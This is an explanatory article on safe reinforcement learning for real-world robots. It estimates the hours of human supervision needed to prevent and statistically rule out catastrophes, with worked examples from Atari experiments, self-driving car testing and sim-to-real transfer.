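# The cost of human supervision in real environments as a constraint on safe learning algorithms

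## Why learning by trial and error needs a supervisor

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error and must not cause serious harm while they learn. Errors do little harm in a simulator, a program that imitates the real setting. In a real environment, a robot that has not yet learned to avoid pedestrians can hit one. The simplest safeguard is a person who watches the system and intervenes by blocking or replacing an action or by taking over the controls. This person is expensive, gets tired and can usually attend to only one machine at a time. The total human effort available for a training run, its supervision budget, therefore limits what a system can learn safely, and researchers have to design learning algorithms around that limit.

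### How reinforcement learning works

Suppose a suitcase-sized delivery robot has to learn to cross streets. Several times a second, its sensors produce a description of the situation, called the state, which includes the robot's position, the distance to the nearest cars and how fast they are approaching. The robot then takes an action, such as waiting, advancing or backing up. The situation changes, and the robot receives a number called the reward. The engineers might give it one point for reaching the far pavement and deduct a hundredth of a point for every second it waits.

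The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over the long run, usually measured as a discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the robot which action was right. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) explain in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this approach suits tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. For example, it is much easier for an engineer to specify that the parcel should arrive than to write down how to judge a gap in traffic.

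To discover how good an action is, the robot must sometimes explore by taking an action that does not look best on current evidence. One common method, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random in a small share of steps. Another, R-max, treats every untried action as excellent until the data show otherwise. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that neither method includes any safeguard against danger, and that cleverer methods could be worse. Suppose the robot makes five decisions a second and 5% of them are random. During a twenty-second red light it will advance at random once or twice, for a fifth of a second each time, and barely leave the kerb. If it instead explores by committing to a whole plan, it will keep advancing until it is in the lane.

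### Why a penalty does not prevent the first accident

Penalizing collisions does not teach a model-free learner to avoid its first one. Such a learner estimates the value of each action directly from the rewards it has received, and its starting estimates are arbitrary. Suppose the engineers subtract 1,000 points whenever the robot touches a car, and the robot's starting estimate for "advance while a van approaches" is zero. The estimate stays near zero until the robot advances and is hit, because the penalty is part of the engineers' reward function and enters the learner's data only when a collision happens. Raising the penalty to a million only makes the estimate fall further after that first collision. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free learner avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action,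 or a similar one, and learned from the result.

Penalties do work at the other end of training. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large one must be. They assumed that once an accident has become unavoidable it happens within H steps, and that the learner then receives −C at every later step. At best, a fatal mistake earns the highest possible reward R for H steps before the accident. Staying safe earns at least the lowest reward r forever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives the condition

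C > (R − r)/γᴴ − R.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed only about 0.11 if the accident comes within 10 steps, and about 1.73 if it can take 100. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result, that some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy safe. In theory any larger penalty does so too, although in practice a huge one can lead to poor exploration. Both results describe an optimal policy, which the robot has only after it has learned, and *Safe Value Functions* states that it does not address how to learn safely.

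An agent may also repeat an accident it has already had. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) reports that agents whose policies are neural networks tend to return periodically to catastrophic states, even in toy problems. As the policy improves, the agent visits those states less often, so its recent training data contain fewer examples of them and the network forgets to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues saw the same pattern in an Atari game, where an agent never stopped causing accidents despite a heavy penalty for them.

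The argument so far assumes a learner without prior knowledge, but engineers can supply some. They can penalise near misses, or write an override that halts the robot whenever a vehicle comes within ten metres. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that climbs automatically when it gets too close to the ground. They note that such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. On a street, designers are unlikely to anticipate every hazard, since there are also roadworks, loose dogs and ambulances on the wrong side of the road.

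The learner can also build a model that predicts the next state, and use it to test an action before trying it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the way chemists avoid some substances to which no human has ever been exposed. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues works this way, and on simulated walking and running robots it committed far fewer safety violations than several model-free methods. It still begins by acting at random to collect data for its model, and its safety guarantee is unlikely to hold in states far from that data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more recent method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods tested, on two simulated control tasks. A reduction of that size could still leave several collisions if the other methods caused many.

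Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that better algorithms cannot remove the difficulty altogether. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has observed tells them apart. Any rule for choosing will pick badly in some possible world, and no later experience can repair the choice. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because the environment resets after each attempt. A car crash breaks that assumption, because good driving afterwards cannot make up for it. The learner therefore needs information from a source other than its own trials, such as a person who already knows about traffic.

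### Which mistakes need preventing

A catastrophe is an outcome the supervisor finds unacceptable even once, such as a robot knocking down a cyclist. A robot that waits through three green lights is only performing poorly, since it can make up the delay later. Saunders and colleagues let the human overseer decide which outcomes are unacceptable under any circumstances and block them, even at the start of training. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead defines catastrophe as irreparable harm. The overseer's definition can be broader, since an overseer may also rule out repairable damage, such as a dented car door.

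In a constrained Markov decision process, a standard formalism for safe learning, the learner receives costs as well as rewards and must keep the costs within limits. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish limits on a cumulative cost from limits that apply at every step. A cumulative limit suits battery use but not collisions, because a robot that averages fewer than one collision per thousand crossings may satisfy the limit and still have hit several people.

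Catastrophes also differ in how late someone can prevent them. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if a correction just beforehand is enough. For example, a supervisor can prevent a collision with a passing van by ordering a stop at the kerb, which takes alertness but very little expertise. Other catastrophes are caused much earlier. In the video game Pong, a player who loses a point has often made the critical error hundreds of frames before. Similarly, the delivery robot might leave the depot with a weak battery, take a route over a railway crossing and stop on the tracks. A supervisor who watches only for trains will notice too late, so preventing this accident takes someone who knows the robot's range and the route.

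Even a locally avoidable accident becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if nothing bad has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions ends in a violation, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Massiani and colleagues work with the complementary set, the viability kernel, which contains every state from which failure can be avoided for all time. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. It travels another 2 metres if the supervisor takes one second to react, so the supervisor must start reacting when the robot is at least 4 metres from the traffic. At twice the speed, that distance is 12 metres, where the danger is much harder to see.

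### What supervisors provide and what it costs

People can help a learning system in several ways, which make very different demands on their time.

| Form of supervision | What the person does for the delivery robot | When the person must be available |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Steers it across the street by remote control while it records | Before training |
| Blocking | Checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones | The whole time |
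| Takeover | Watches, and steers it out of trouble | The whole time |
| Label | Marks recorded crossings as safe or dangerous | Any time afterwards |
| Answer to a query | Gives the right action when the robot requests it | On call |
| Physical reset | Carries it back to the kerb when it is stuck | Nearby |

Demonstrating a task takes skill, and the number of demonstrations is a poor guide to how useful they are. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained a small robot arm to put a cube in a tray. With 43 demonstrations recorded inside a small taped area, it succeeded there in 10 of 10 trials. An earlier version, trained on 51 demonstrations spread over a wider area, succeeded in 8 of 20. Saunders and colleagues point out that demonstrations also don't guarantee safety, because the learned policy's actions may be unsafe wherever they deviate from the human's, and later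 trial and error can bring catastrophic behaviour back.

Blocking can prevent the first accident, but the person must judge every action before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues slowed their test games down to make this possible. Software can be slowed down, unlike traffic on a real street, but the learner then gets less experience per hour.

Letting a person take over from a robot requires more human time than the corrections alone. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) improved the policies of a wheeled robot with an arm in 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task. Human corrections made up at most 20% of the data, but someone still had to watch while the rest was collected to know when to step in. The need for corrections can shrink during training, as it did in *Precise and Dexterous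 Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where operators intervened less as the policy improved and robots reached a 100% success rate on nearly all tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, object that this arrangement requires one person for each robot, and that people become slower and less accurate as they tire. In their test of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, the robot with a human helper had no success until 42 minutes into training. A robot with an AI model as its helper had reached a 90% success rate by then. Chen and colleagues blame inconsistent human corrections, and they may be right, but the AI helper also kept the robot out of irrelevant parts of the workspace, so the comparison does not show how much of the delay those corrections caused.

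Much of this labour has little to do with safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, studied when operators have to step in. The arm may oscillate around one spot, drift away from its target because the learner has misjudged the value of its actions, get stuck near the object, or head for an obstacle. The operator is clearly preventing damage only in the last case. In the others, the operator is helping the robot learn, which takes up the same working hours. Automation can take over some of this help, but the system described in *UniIntervene* (2026) still uses humans for failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike anything in the training data.

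Labels are the easiest kind of help to schedule, since a person can go through recordings the next morning. By then any harm has happened, so a label on real behaviour can only prevent a repetition. Queries can prevent the harm itself if the learner asks in time, but that condition is hard to meet. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in general, any algorithm either queries its human mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Avoiding both requires further assumptions about what there is to learn.

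Resetting a real environment takes effort, whereas a simulator can restore the starting position with one command. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation with few resets, the success rate peaked right after each reset of the scene and then fell. The effort also varies: lifting a robot off a kerb takes a minute, but retrieving it from a canal may take an afternoon. *Leave no Trace* (2017), an early method for reducing manual resets, treated all resets as equally bad and listed this as a limitation. Telrandhe and Sharma propose penalising each practice attempt for its time, joint wear and human interventions, with weights chosen by the operator. Under this scheme, a robot requests help when the penalty for another attempt would exceed the likely benefit.

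### Safe exploration and scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, listed these difficulties under separate headings and explained both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the robot experiment without very bad results. It should try out mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Scalable oversight is the problem of teaching the robot the right behaviour when the true objective is impractical to evaluate often. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object. One suggestion was to show the robot its true reward only some of the time and have it learn more easily checked signs of how well it is doing, such as visible dirt on the floor.

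One way to explore safely is to have a person check any action that might be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues noted that this is limited by the oversight problem, because the learner may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for people to check. The delivery robot makes five decisions a second, or 18,000 an hour. If a person took one second to judge each decision, checking an hour of driving would take five hours.

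The learner would therefore have to tell risky actions from harmless ones itself, and have something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which is difficult in the middle of a road. But a robot that could recognise every danger would hardly need a supervisor. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem with algorithms in which the learner has to recognise only that a situation is unlike those it has already asked about, whether or not the situation is dangerous.

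## Estimating the hours of human supervision

Checking every decision of the delivery robot would take a person five hours for each hour of driving, which is too much for a long training run. Instead, a person can check only the early decisions and use them to train a blocker, a classifier that imitates the person's choices about which actions to stop. The person can stop checking once the classifier is reliable. Someone planning such a run needs to know how many hours the checking will take, and how many more it would take to show that the finished system rarely causes a catastrophe.

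### The price of an example of danger

Saunders and colleagues estimated the checking time with a short formula. An observation is one situation together with the action the learner proposes in it, and the overseer labels each observation as safe or catastrophic. If the classifier needs N_all labelled observations and the overseer spends t_human seconds on each, the overseer's total time C is

C = t_human × N_all.

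Most of these observations are harmless. A robot waiting at a red light for twenty seconds produces a hundred of them, and they teach the classifier very little about stepping in front of a van. The scarce ingredient is examples of danger. Let N_cat be the number of catastrophic observations the classifier needs, and let ρ be the number of observations of any kind that the overseer sees for each catastrophic one. Then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

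C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

A catastrophic observation here is an attempt and not an accident, because the overseer blocks the action before it takes effect.

In the video game Pong, Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the player's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. The overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempt to enter the forbidden zone, and 120 such attempts were enough to train the classifier. The estimated supervision time is therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

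Supervision took this little time because the agent was still learning and kept steering into the zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already behaved this well would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without pause, or 67 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. Each example of danger would have taken 22 hours of the overseer's time, compared with a little over two minutes when the agent was still learning.

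Training a blocker can still be worthwhile for an agent that so rarely does anything dangerous, because the agent may not keep its good habits in a slightly different environment. The delivery robot also makes 100,000 decisions in about five and a half hours, so at a rate of one attempt per 100,000 observations, it would try something catastrophic more than once in an eight-hour day.

The formula is true by definition, which limits its use for forecasting. A planner can measure t_human in an afternoon. The ratio ρ changes as the learner improves, so a figure from the first hour will be too low for the tenth. The planner learns N_cat only when the classifier passes a test on held-out labelled data, and N_cat depends on how varied the dangers are. The forbidden zone in Pong always looked the same, but the player in Road Runner can die in more varied ways, and about 20,000 labelled frames did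 not produce a classifier that stopped every death.

On a street, where the supervisor watches in real time, crossings are easier to count than single decisions. Suppose a crossing takes 30 seconds, the untrained robot makes a dangerous move in one crossing out of 20, and the classifier needs 600 examples of dangerous moves because traffic is more varied than Pong. The supervisor has to watch 12,000 crossings, which takes 100 hours. If the robot is already trained and makes a dangerous move in only one crossing out of 1,000, collecting 600 examples takes 5,000 hours.

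Examples can also take a long time to collect because the learner has not yet found the danger. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a character explores a series of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of the time might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee those frames. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, this would take two and a half years without a break. Even at 0.1 seconds, which they treat as the fastest a person can label, it would take about 2,800 hours. The person cannot stop early, because a classifier that has seen only the first few rooms may not recognise a ledge in a later one. The experiments in Pong and the other two games avoided this problem because all the chosen catastrophes could happen right at the start.

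### How a later experiment kept labelling short

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, applied the same formula to simulated control tasks and needed only three to five hours of labelling. Labelling took about three hours for a puck that had to reach a target without entering a black area, and the same for a two-jointed arm that had to avoid a vertical bar. It took about five hours for a four-legged robot that ran between barriers or past an obstacle.

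Their overseer spent about 0.1 seconds on each label. Labeling was this fast because only contact with the obstacle counted as unsafe, so the person never had to judge whether a moving puck could still stop in time. The algorithm did this by predicting several steps ahead with a learned model and checking whether the predicted path ended in the obstacle. At this rate, three hours yield about 108,000 labels, more than five times as many as the overseer in Pong produced in over four hours. At the Pong overseer's rate, the same labels would have taken 24 hours.

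Xu and colleagues also did two things to keep ρ low. During the labelling period, they hid the penalty for hitting the obstacle from the learner, so that it did not quickly learn to stay away. They also started some attempts close to the obstacle. For the delivery robot, this would mean withholding the penalty for dangerous moves for a while and starting some practice runs at the kerb of a busy road instead of at the depot. They suggest that training the classifier on old logs that already contain catastrophes could reduce supervision further without creating new danger.

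A collision with the obstacle harms nobody in a simulator, but on a real street both devices would make the robot attempt dangerous moves more often, and the supervisor would have to catch every one. For a fixed number of examples, the expected number of accidents does not depend on how far apart the attempts are, as long as the supervisor's miss rate stays the same. A supervisor who misses 1% of 120 attempts will let through 1.2 on average, whether they arrive within four hours or over 110 days. Grouping the dangerous attempts together therefore saves time without adding accidents. The miss rate might rise, however, if hazards come too quickly for the supervisor to handle, or if the supervisor's attention lapses during months when almost nothing happens.

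### Showing that a catastrophe is rare

Once the supervisor has little left to correct, someone has to decide whether the system can run alone. Suppose that every street crossing carries the same independent probability p of a collision. The probability of n crossings in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough crossings that such a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring at rate p:

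(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence it becomes 0.7.

To show that fewer than one crossing in 10,000 ends in a collision, the robot must complete 30,000 crossings without a collision. At 30 seconds each, that is 250 hours of supervised driving. A limit of one in a million requires 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. By the same rule, if a supervisor watches a short pilot run of 240 crossings and sees no dangerous move, the true rate of dangerous moves could still be as high as one in 80.

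The rule resembles the labelling formula, since ρ is 1/p when p is the share of observations that are dangerous attempts. Collecting 120 examples takes about 120/p observations, whereas showing that the rate is below p takes only 3/p. Testing still usually requires more observations because its p is so much smaller. A tester has to rule out an accident that might happen once in millions of trials, while an overseer collecting examples wants a learner that errs often.

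*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. The report assumed an average speed of 25 miles per hour, at which 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years. With a safety driver in every car, that is 11 million hours of supervision, or a year's full-time work for about 5,500 people. Less severe outcomes are more common, so testing for them takes far fewer hours.

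| Outcome | Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Miles required without one | Safety-driver hours at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 156,000 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 64,000 |

These mileages are minimums. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times as safe would fail to do so about one time in four.

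Any death also raises the mileage required. Kalra and Paddock's general formula gives the distance at which a fleet no better than the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of so few deaths. After one death, the 3 in 3/p becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. After two deaths, it is about 578 million. More ambitious claims require far more driving. To have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, when its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, testers would need 11 billion miles, or around 450 million hours behind the wheel.

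Failures are also hard to count while a supervisor is present, because the supervisor prevents them. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each takeover afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed without it. A record without failures therefore depends partly on these judgements, and a developer who is too lenient will count a failure as an unnecessary takeover.

### Waymo's driverless mileage

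Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, according to Waymo, the total had been just over 220 million, so the fleet was adding about four million miles a week. At that pace it would have passed 275 million about a week later. Supervising the 271.3 million miles at 25 miles per hour would have taken safety drivers almost 11 million hours.

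Waymo gathered these miles only after removing the safety drivers, though remote staff still advise the cars in unusual situations. It therefore could not use the mileage to decide whether removing the drivers was safe. Waymo makes that decision in a separate review, checking each new version of the vehicle's hardware and software against set criteria before release. It also cites research that shows the technology's potential without relying on accumulated mileage. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

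The 275 million miles would also have to be free of deaths, but they were not. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting one death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and counting both raises it to 578 million. At four million miles a week, and with no further deaths, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027.

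The comparison includes both deaths, although neither seems to have been the Waymo's fault, because the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths in crashes that one of the drivers did nothing to cause. Excluding such deaths for Waymo alone would be unfair, and excluding them for everyone would lower the human rate and so raise the mileage required.

The distance required also depends on the benchmark. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, starts from a round 100 million miles between fatal crashes, which means a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one. He adds that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about twelve years old. If drivers of new cars had half the average death rate, a fleet would need twice the distance to match them. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary widely by place.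 It states that it has not yet driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it operates.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had been in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that its local benchmark for human drivers would predict over the same distance. They had been in roughly 180 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the predicted 1,020. Waymo calculated these figures itself, using crash reports that it must file with the federal safety regulator and mileage that it discloses voluntarily. IIHS points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that American companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. A large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, unless the software has a rare fault that leads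 mainly to fatal crashes.

Waymo also pools miles from many software versions, because separating them would leave too few for each version. The 3/p rule assumes that the system doesn't change during the test. A system that is still learning violates this assumption, because each update makes the earlier failure-free record weaker evidence about the current policy. Testers can freeze the policy before they start counting, but they have to restart the count if they resume training.

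### Whether more efficient algorithms would remove the cost

Learning algorithms need less experience than they did in the Atari experiments of 2017, which reduces the hours of supervision for short tasks. The robot arms in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* learned their tasks within 2.5 hours, and a person can watch for that long without training a classifier to take over. In longer runs, the effect of an improvement depends on which term of the formula it changes. Saunders and colleagues discuss most of the options below.

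| Improvement | What it reduces | What it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that learns from fewer examples | N_cat | Nothing in the formula |
| A learner that needs less experience | The wait until it has met every kind of danger | ρ, because it soon stops attempting dangerous actions |
| A learner that seeks out danger early | ρ | The number of dangerous attempts per hour |
| Calling the person only near danger or in unfamiliar places | The number of observations the person sees | t_human, and the risk that no one is watching |
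| Asking the person to explain each label | N_cat | t_human |
| A learner that predicts catastrophes with a model | The number of dangerous attempts | ρ |

The most straightforward way to reduce supervision time is to improve the classifier. If the Pong classifier had needed 12 examples instead of 120, the overseer would have finished in under half an hour with the beginner agent and in 11 days with the competent one.

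A more efficient learner can increase the hours of supervision needed. Suppose that a faster agent in Pong had made only 40 dangerous attempts at the early rate of one in 166, then dropped to the other agent's rate of one in 100,000. The overseer would have collected the first 40 examples in an hour and a half, but the other 80 would have taken 74 days. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or that have practised finding catastrophes in a simulator. An efficient learner does help in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where the overseer spends most of the time waiting for the agent to reach new rooms.

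Calling the person only when necessary could save even more time. If an algorithm could pick out the 1% of observations that contain all the dangerous attempts, the 110 days with the competent agent would shrink to about 27 hours. But a person who has been doing something else needs time to take in the scene. At five seconds per label instead of 0.8, the 27 hours would become 167. The algorithm must also never miss a new kind of catastrophe, because nobody would be watching when the catastrophe happened.

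None of the improvements in the table changes the 3/p rule, which depends only on how rare the catastrophe has to be and how confident the tester wants to be. Using more robots shortens the calendar time, but it reduces the hours of supervision only if one person can watch several robots at once. Suppose one of those robot arms made an attempt every 30 seconds for 2.5 hours, and none of its 300 attempts did any damage. Even if its policy had stayed the same throughout, the tester could conclude only that the rate of damage is probably below one in 100 attempts. A rate of one in 100 would mean an accident about every 50 minutes.

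## Training in a simulator and transferring to the real world

A robot can do some or all of its training in a simulator, where it can drive into traffic thousands of times without hurting anyone and without a person watching. The delivery robot could learn entirely in the simulator, start there and finish on the street under supervision, or train on the street from the first day.

| Route | Where harm can occur | Where people spend time |
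|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | On the street, once the finished robot starts work | Building, fitting and checking the simulator; test drives |
| Simulator, then supervised street practice | During street practice and afterwards | The same, plus watching, correcting and resetting the robot |
| Street from the start | From the first action onwards | Watching, correcting and resetting throughout, or building an automatic guard |

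Training entirely in simulation needs the least supervision, but it works only if the robot behaves much the same way in the real world. The difference in behaviour, called the sim-to-real gap, is small on some tasks. In *Squint* (2026), policies trained for 15 minutes in simulation succeeded in 96.1% of simulated attempts at eight tasks and 91.3% of 80 real attempts. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% over 500 real trials, while its safety rate stayed at about 99%. Its training had emphasised the worst outcomes, which made it cautious. The laboratory also had the same layout as the simulation, a match that a robot on a street could not rely on.

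### Fitting the simulator to measurements

A simulator computes the robot's next state from its current state and action, using numbers such as the robot's mass, the grip of its tyres and the delay of its brakes. Engineers estimate these numbers by system identification. They drive the real robot around an empty yard and record its commands and movements. Then they replay the commands in the simulator and search for the parameter values ξ that bring the simulated movements closest to the recorded ones, for instance by minimising

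Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f_ξ(sₜ, aₜ)‖²,

where sₜ and aₜ are the recorded state and action at step t, and f_ξ is the simulator's prediction of the next state.

The recordings have to cover varied driving. Suppose the real robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but the simulated one needs only 1.6. The engineers could weaken the simulated brakes to slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second instead of 1.25. Or they could keep the brakes and add a delay of 0.2 seconds before they engage. Either change reproduces the measured 2 metres. At 4 metres per second, however, the simulated robot stops in 8 metres with the weaker brakes and 7.2 with the delayed ones, so a robot that trained with the wrong explanation could end up 80 centimetres into the road.

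Sometimes no parameter values make the simulator match the real world well. Engineers can then train a second model to predict the simulator's errors and add its corrections, as the builders of a drone-racing system did with data from real flights. Hsu, Ren and colleagues mention another option in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*: choosing the parameters that lead to the best performance on the real task instead of those that best match the real world. This search requires real runs, which someone has to watch.

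Before relying on a simulator, engineers should check that policies that do better in simulation also do better in the real world. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several versions of a policy, saved during training, on a real robot. Real success generally rose with simulated success, though the correlation was imperfect. A simulator can be useful even if the two success rates differ. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), the simulated conditions varied so widely that success was often lower in simulation than on the real robot. Several competing methods did well in simulation but transferred poorly. These checks also require supervision. Testing ten versions of the delivery robot's policy on 100 crossings each would take more than eight hours.

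### Varying physics and appearance at random

Even a well-fitted simulator describes the robot only as it was when it was measured. Tyres wear down, and rain makes the road slippery. Domain randomization prepares the robot for such changes by training one policy in many versions of the simulator. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain quantity, and each simulated robot is assigned values sampled from those ranges. The policy is trained to do well on average across the versions, without receiving those values as input.

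Appearance can vary in the same way. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-guided arm trained to lift a cube while the lighting, camera position, floor colour and image brightness varied between simulated copies. The paper also compares two policies for a four-legged robot, one trained in 128 randomized copies and the other in 8,192. Both performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy from 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward.

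Randomizing physical parameters doesn't make up for a crude simulator. Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, using a detailed racing simulator in place of the real world. Randomizing tyre grip, mass, engine torque and inertia did not help an agent pretrained only on a simple vehicle model. When the pretraining data also included laps from the detailed simulator on another track, randomization raised the distance between failures from 11.3 to 13.3 miles.

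Averaging over many versions can also hide danger. Suppose one simulated pavement in ten is icy, and the robot slides into the road on 10% of its icy crossings and never otherwise. Its average rate is 1%, which would satisfy a limit of 2%, but on a real icy street the rate is 10%. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the robot avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ. At each step of training, several simulators with different physics predict the result of the same action. The algorithm adds the variance of their predictions, multiplied by a constant λ, to the action's safety cost. Braking late at the kerb then has a high safety cost, because the robot's next position depends heavily on the ice, so the robot learns to slow down earlier. The method has a safety guarantee that holds if the real street does not differ too much from the simulated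 ones. However, the robot may also avoid safe places that the simulators cannot predict well.

### Learning a backup controller in simulation

A safety system trained in simulation can protect a robot that continues learning in the real world. Hsu and colleagues developed such a system at Princeton in 2022. Their robot learns one policy for reaching the goal and a backup policy only for staying away from obstacles. A safety critic, a network that predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle, determines which policy controls the robot.

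The critic learns from a margin g, which can be minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that it reaches zero on contact. For an observation oₜ and an action aₜ, the critic's value Q follows the rule

Q(oₜ, aₜ) = (1 − γ) g(sₜ) + γ max{ g(sₜ), minₐ Q(oₜ₊₁, a) }.

When γ is close to 1, Q is approximately the worst margin the robot will experience from now on if it takes this action and then does everything it can to stay clear. Suppose the delivery robot is about to advance, and even with the best evasive driving its distance from a van would shrink from 3 metres to 1.2 and then 0.3 before growing again. Q is then −0.3, and if the engineers require a clearance of half a metre, the backup policy takes over. Training starts with γ at 0.8, so the critic's estimate depends mainly on immediate danger, and gradually raises γ towards 1.

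Earlier safety critics learned only from a yes-or-no label for collisions, so they needed examples of crashes. This critic also learns from near misses, since passing a table at 5 centimetres produces a worse margin than passing it at 50. In simulation, the backup policy controls the robot most of the time at first, because it has to become competent before it can keep the robot safe. The goal-seeking policy gradually takes over and the critic overrides it more consistently, so by the end of training the goal-seeking policy has practised with the safety override in place.

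The next stage, which Hsu and colleagues call the Lab, is a controlled setting closer to the robot's future workplace. The guard is active there from the first step, which reduced collisions during training by 4% to 77% across five kinds of Lab, compared with earlier safe-learning methods. When they skipped the simulator stage in three of the Labs, collisions rose by 11%, 60% and 65%. All of these Labs were themselves simulated, but the results indicate how many collisions a supervisor in a real training hall would have to prevent.

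The required clearance is hard to choose. In the most realistic Lab, the robot succeeded in 67.8% of tests with a clearance of 0.05, 78.6% with 0.10 and 76.2% with 0.15. A robot that keeps too far from one obstacle can trap itself near another. On a street, for example, it might back away from a van into the path of a bicycle.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which gives the robot a cautious policy from a simulator and a limit on the total safety cost of a run. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the limit is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, a robot that has used up 0.3 may go ahead. If it has used up 0.6, the total would be 1.1, so the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes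 a penalty for uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot collects data, so the cautious policy steps in less often.

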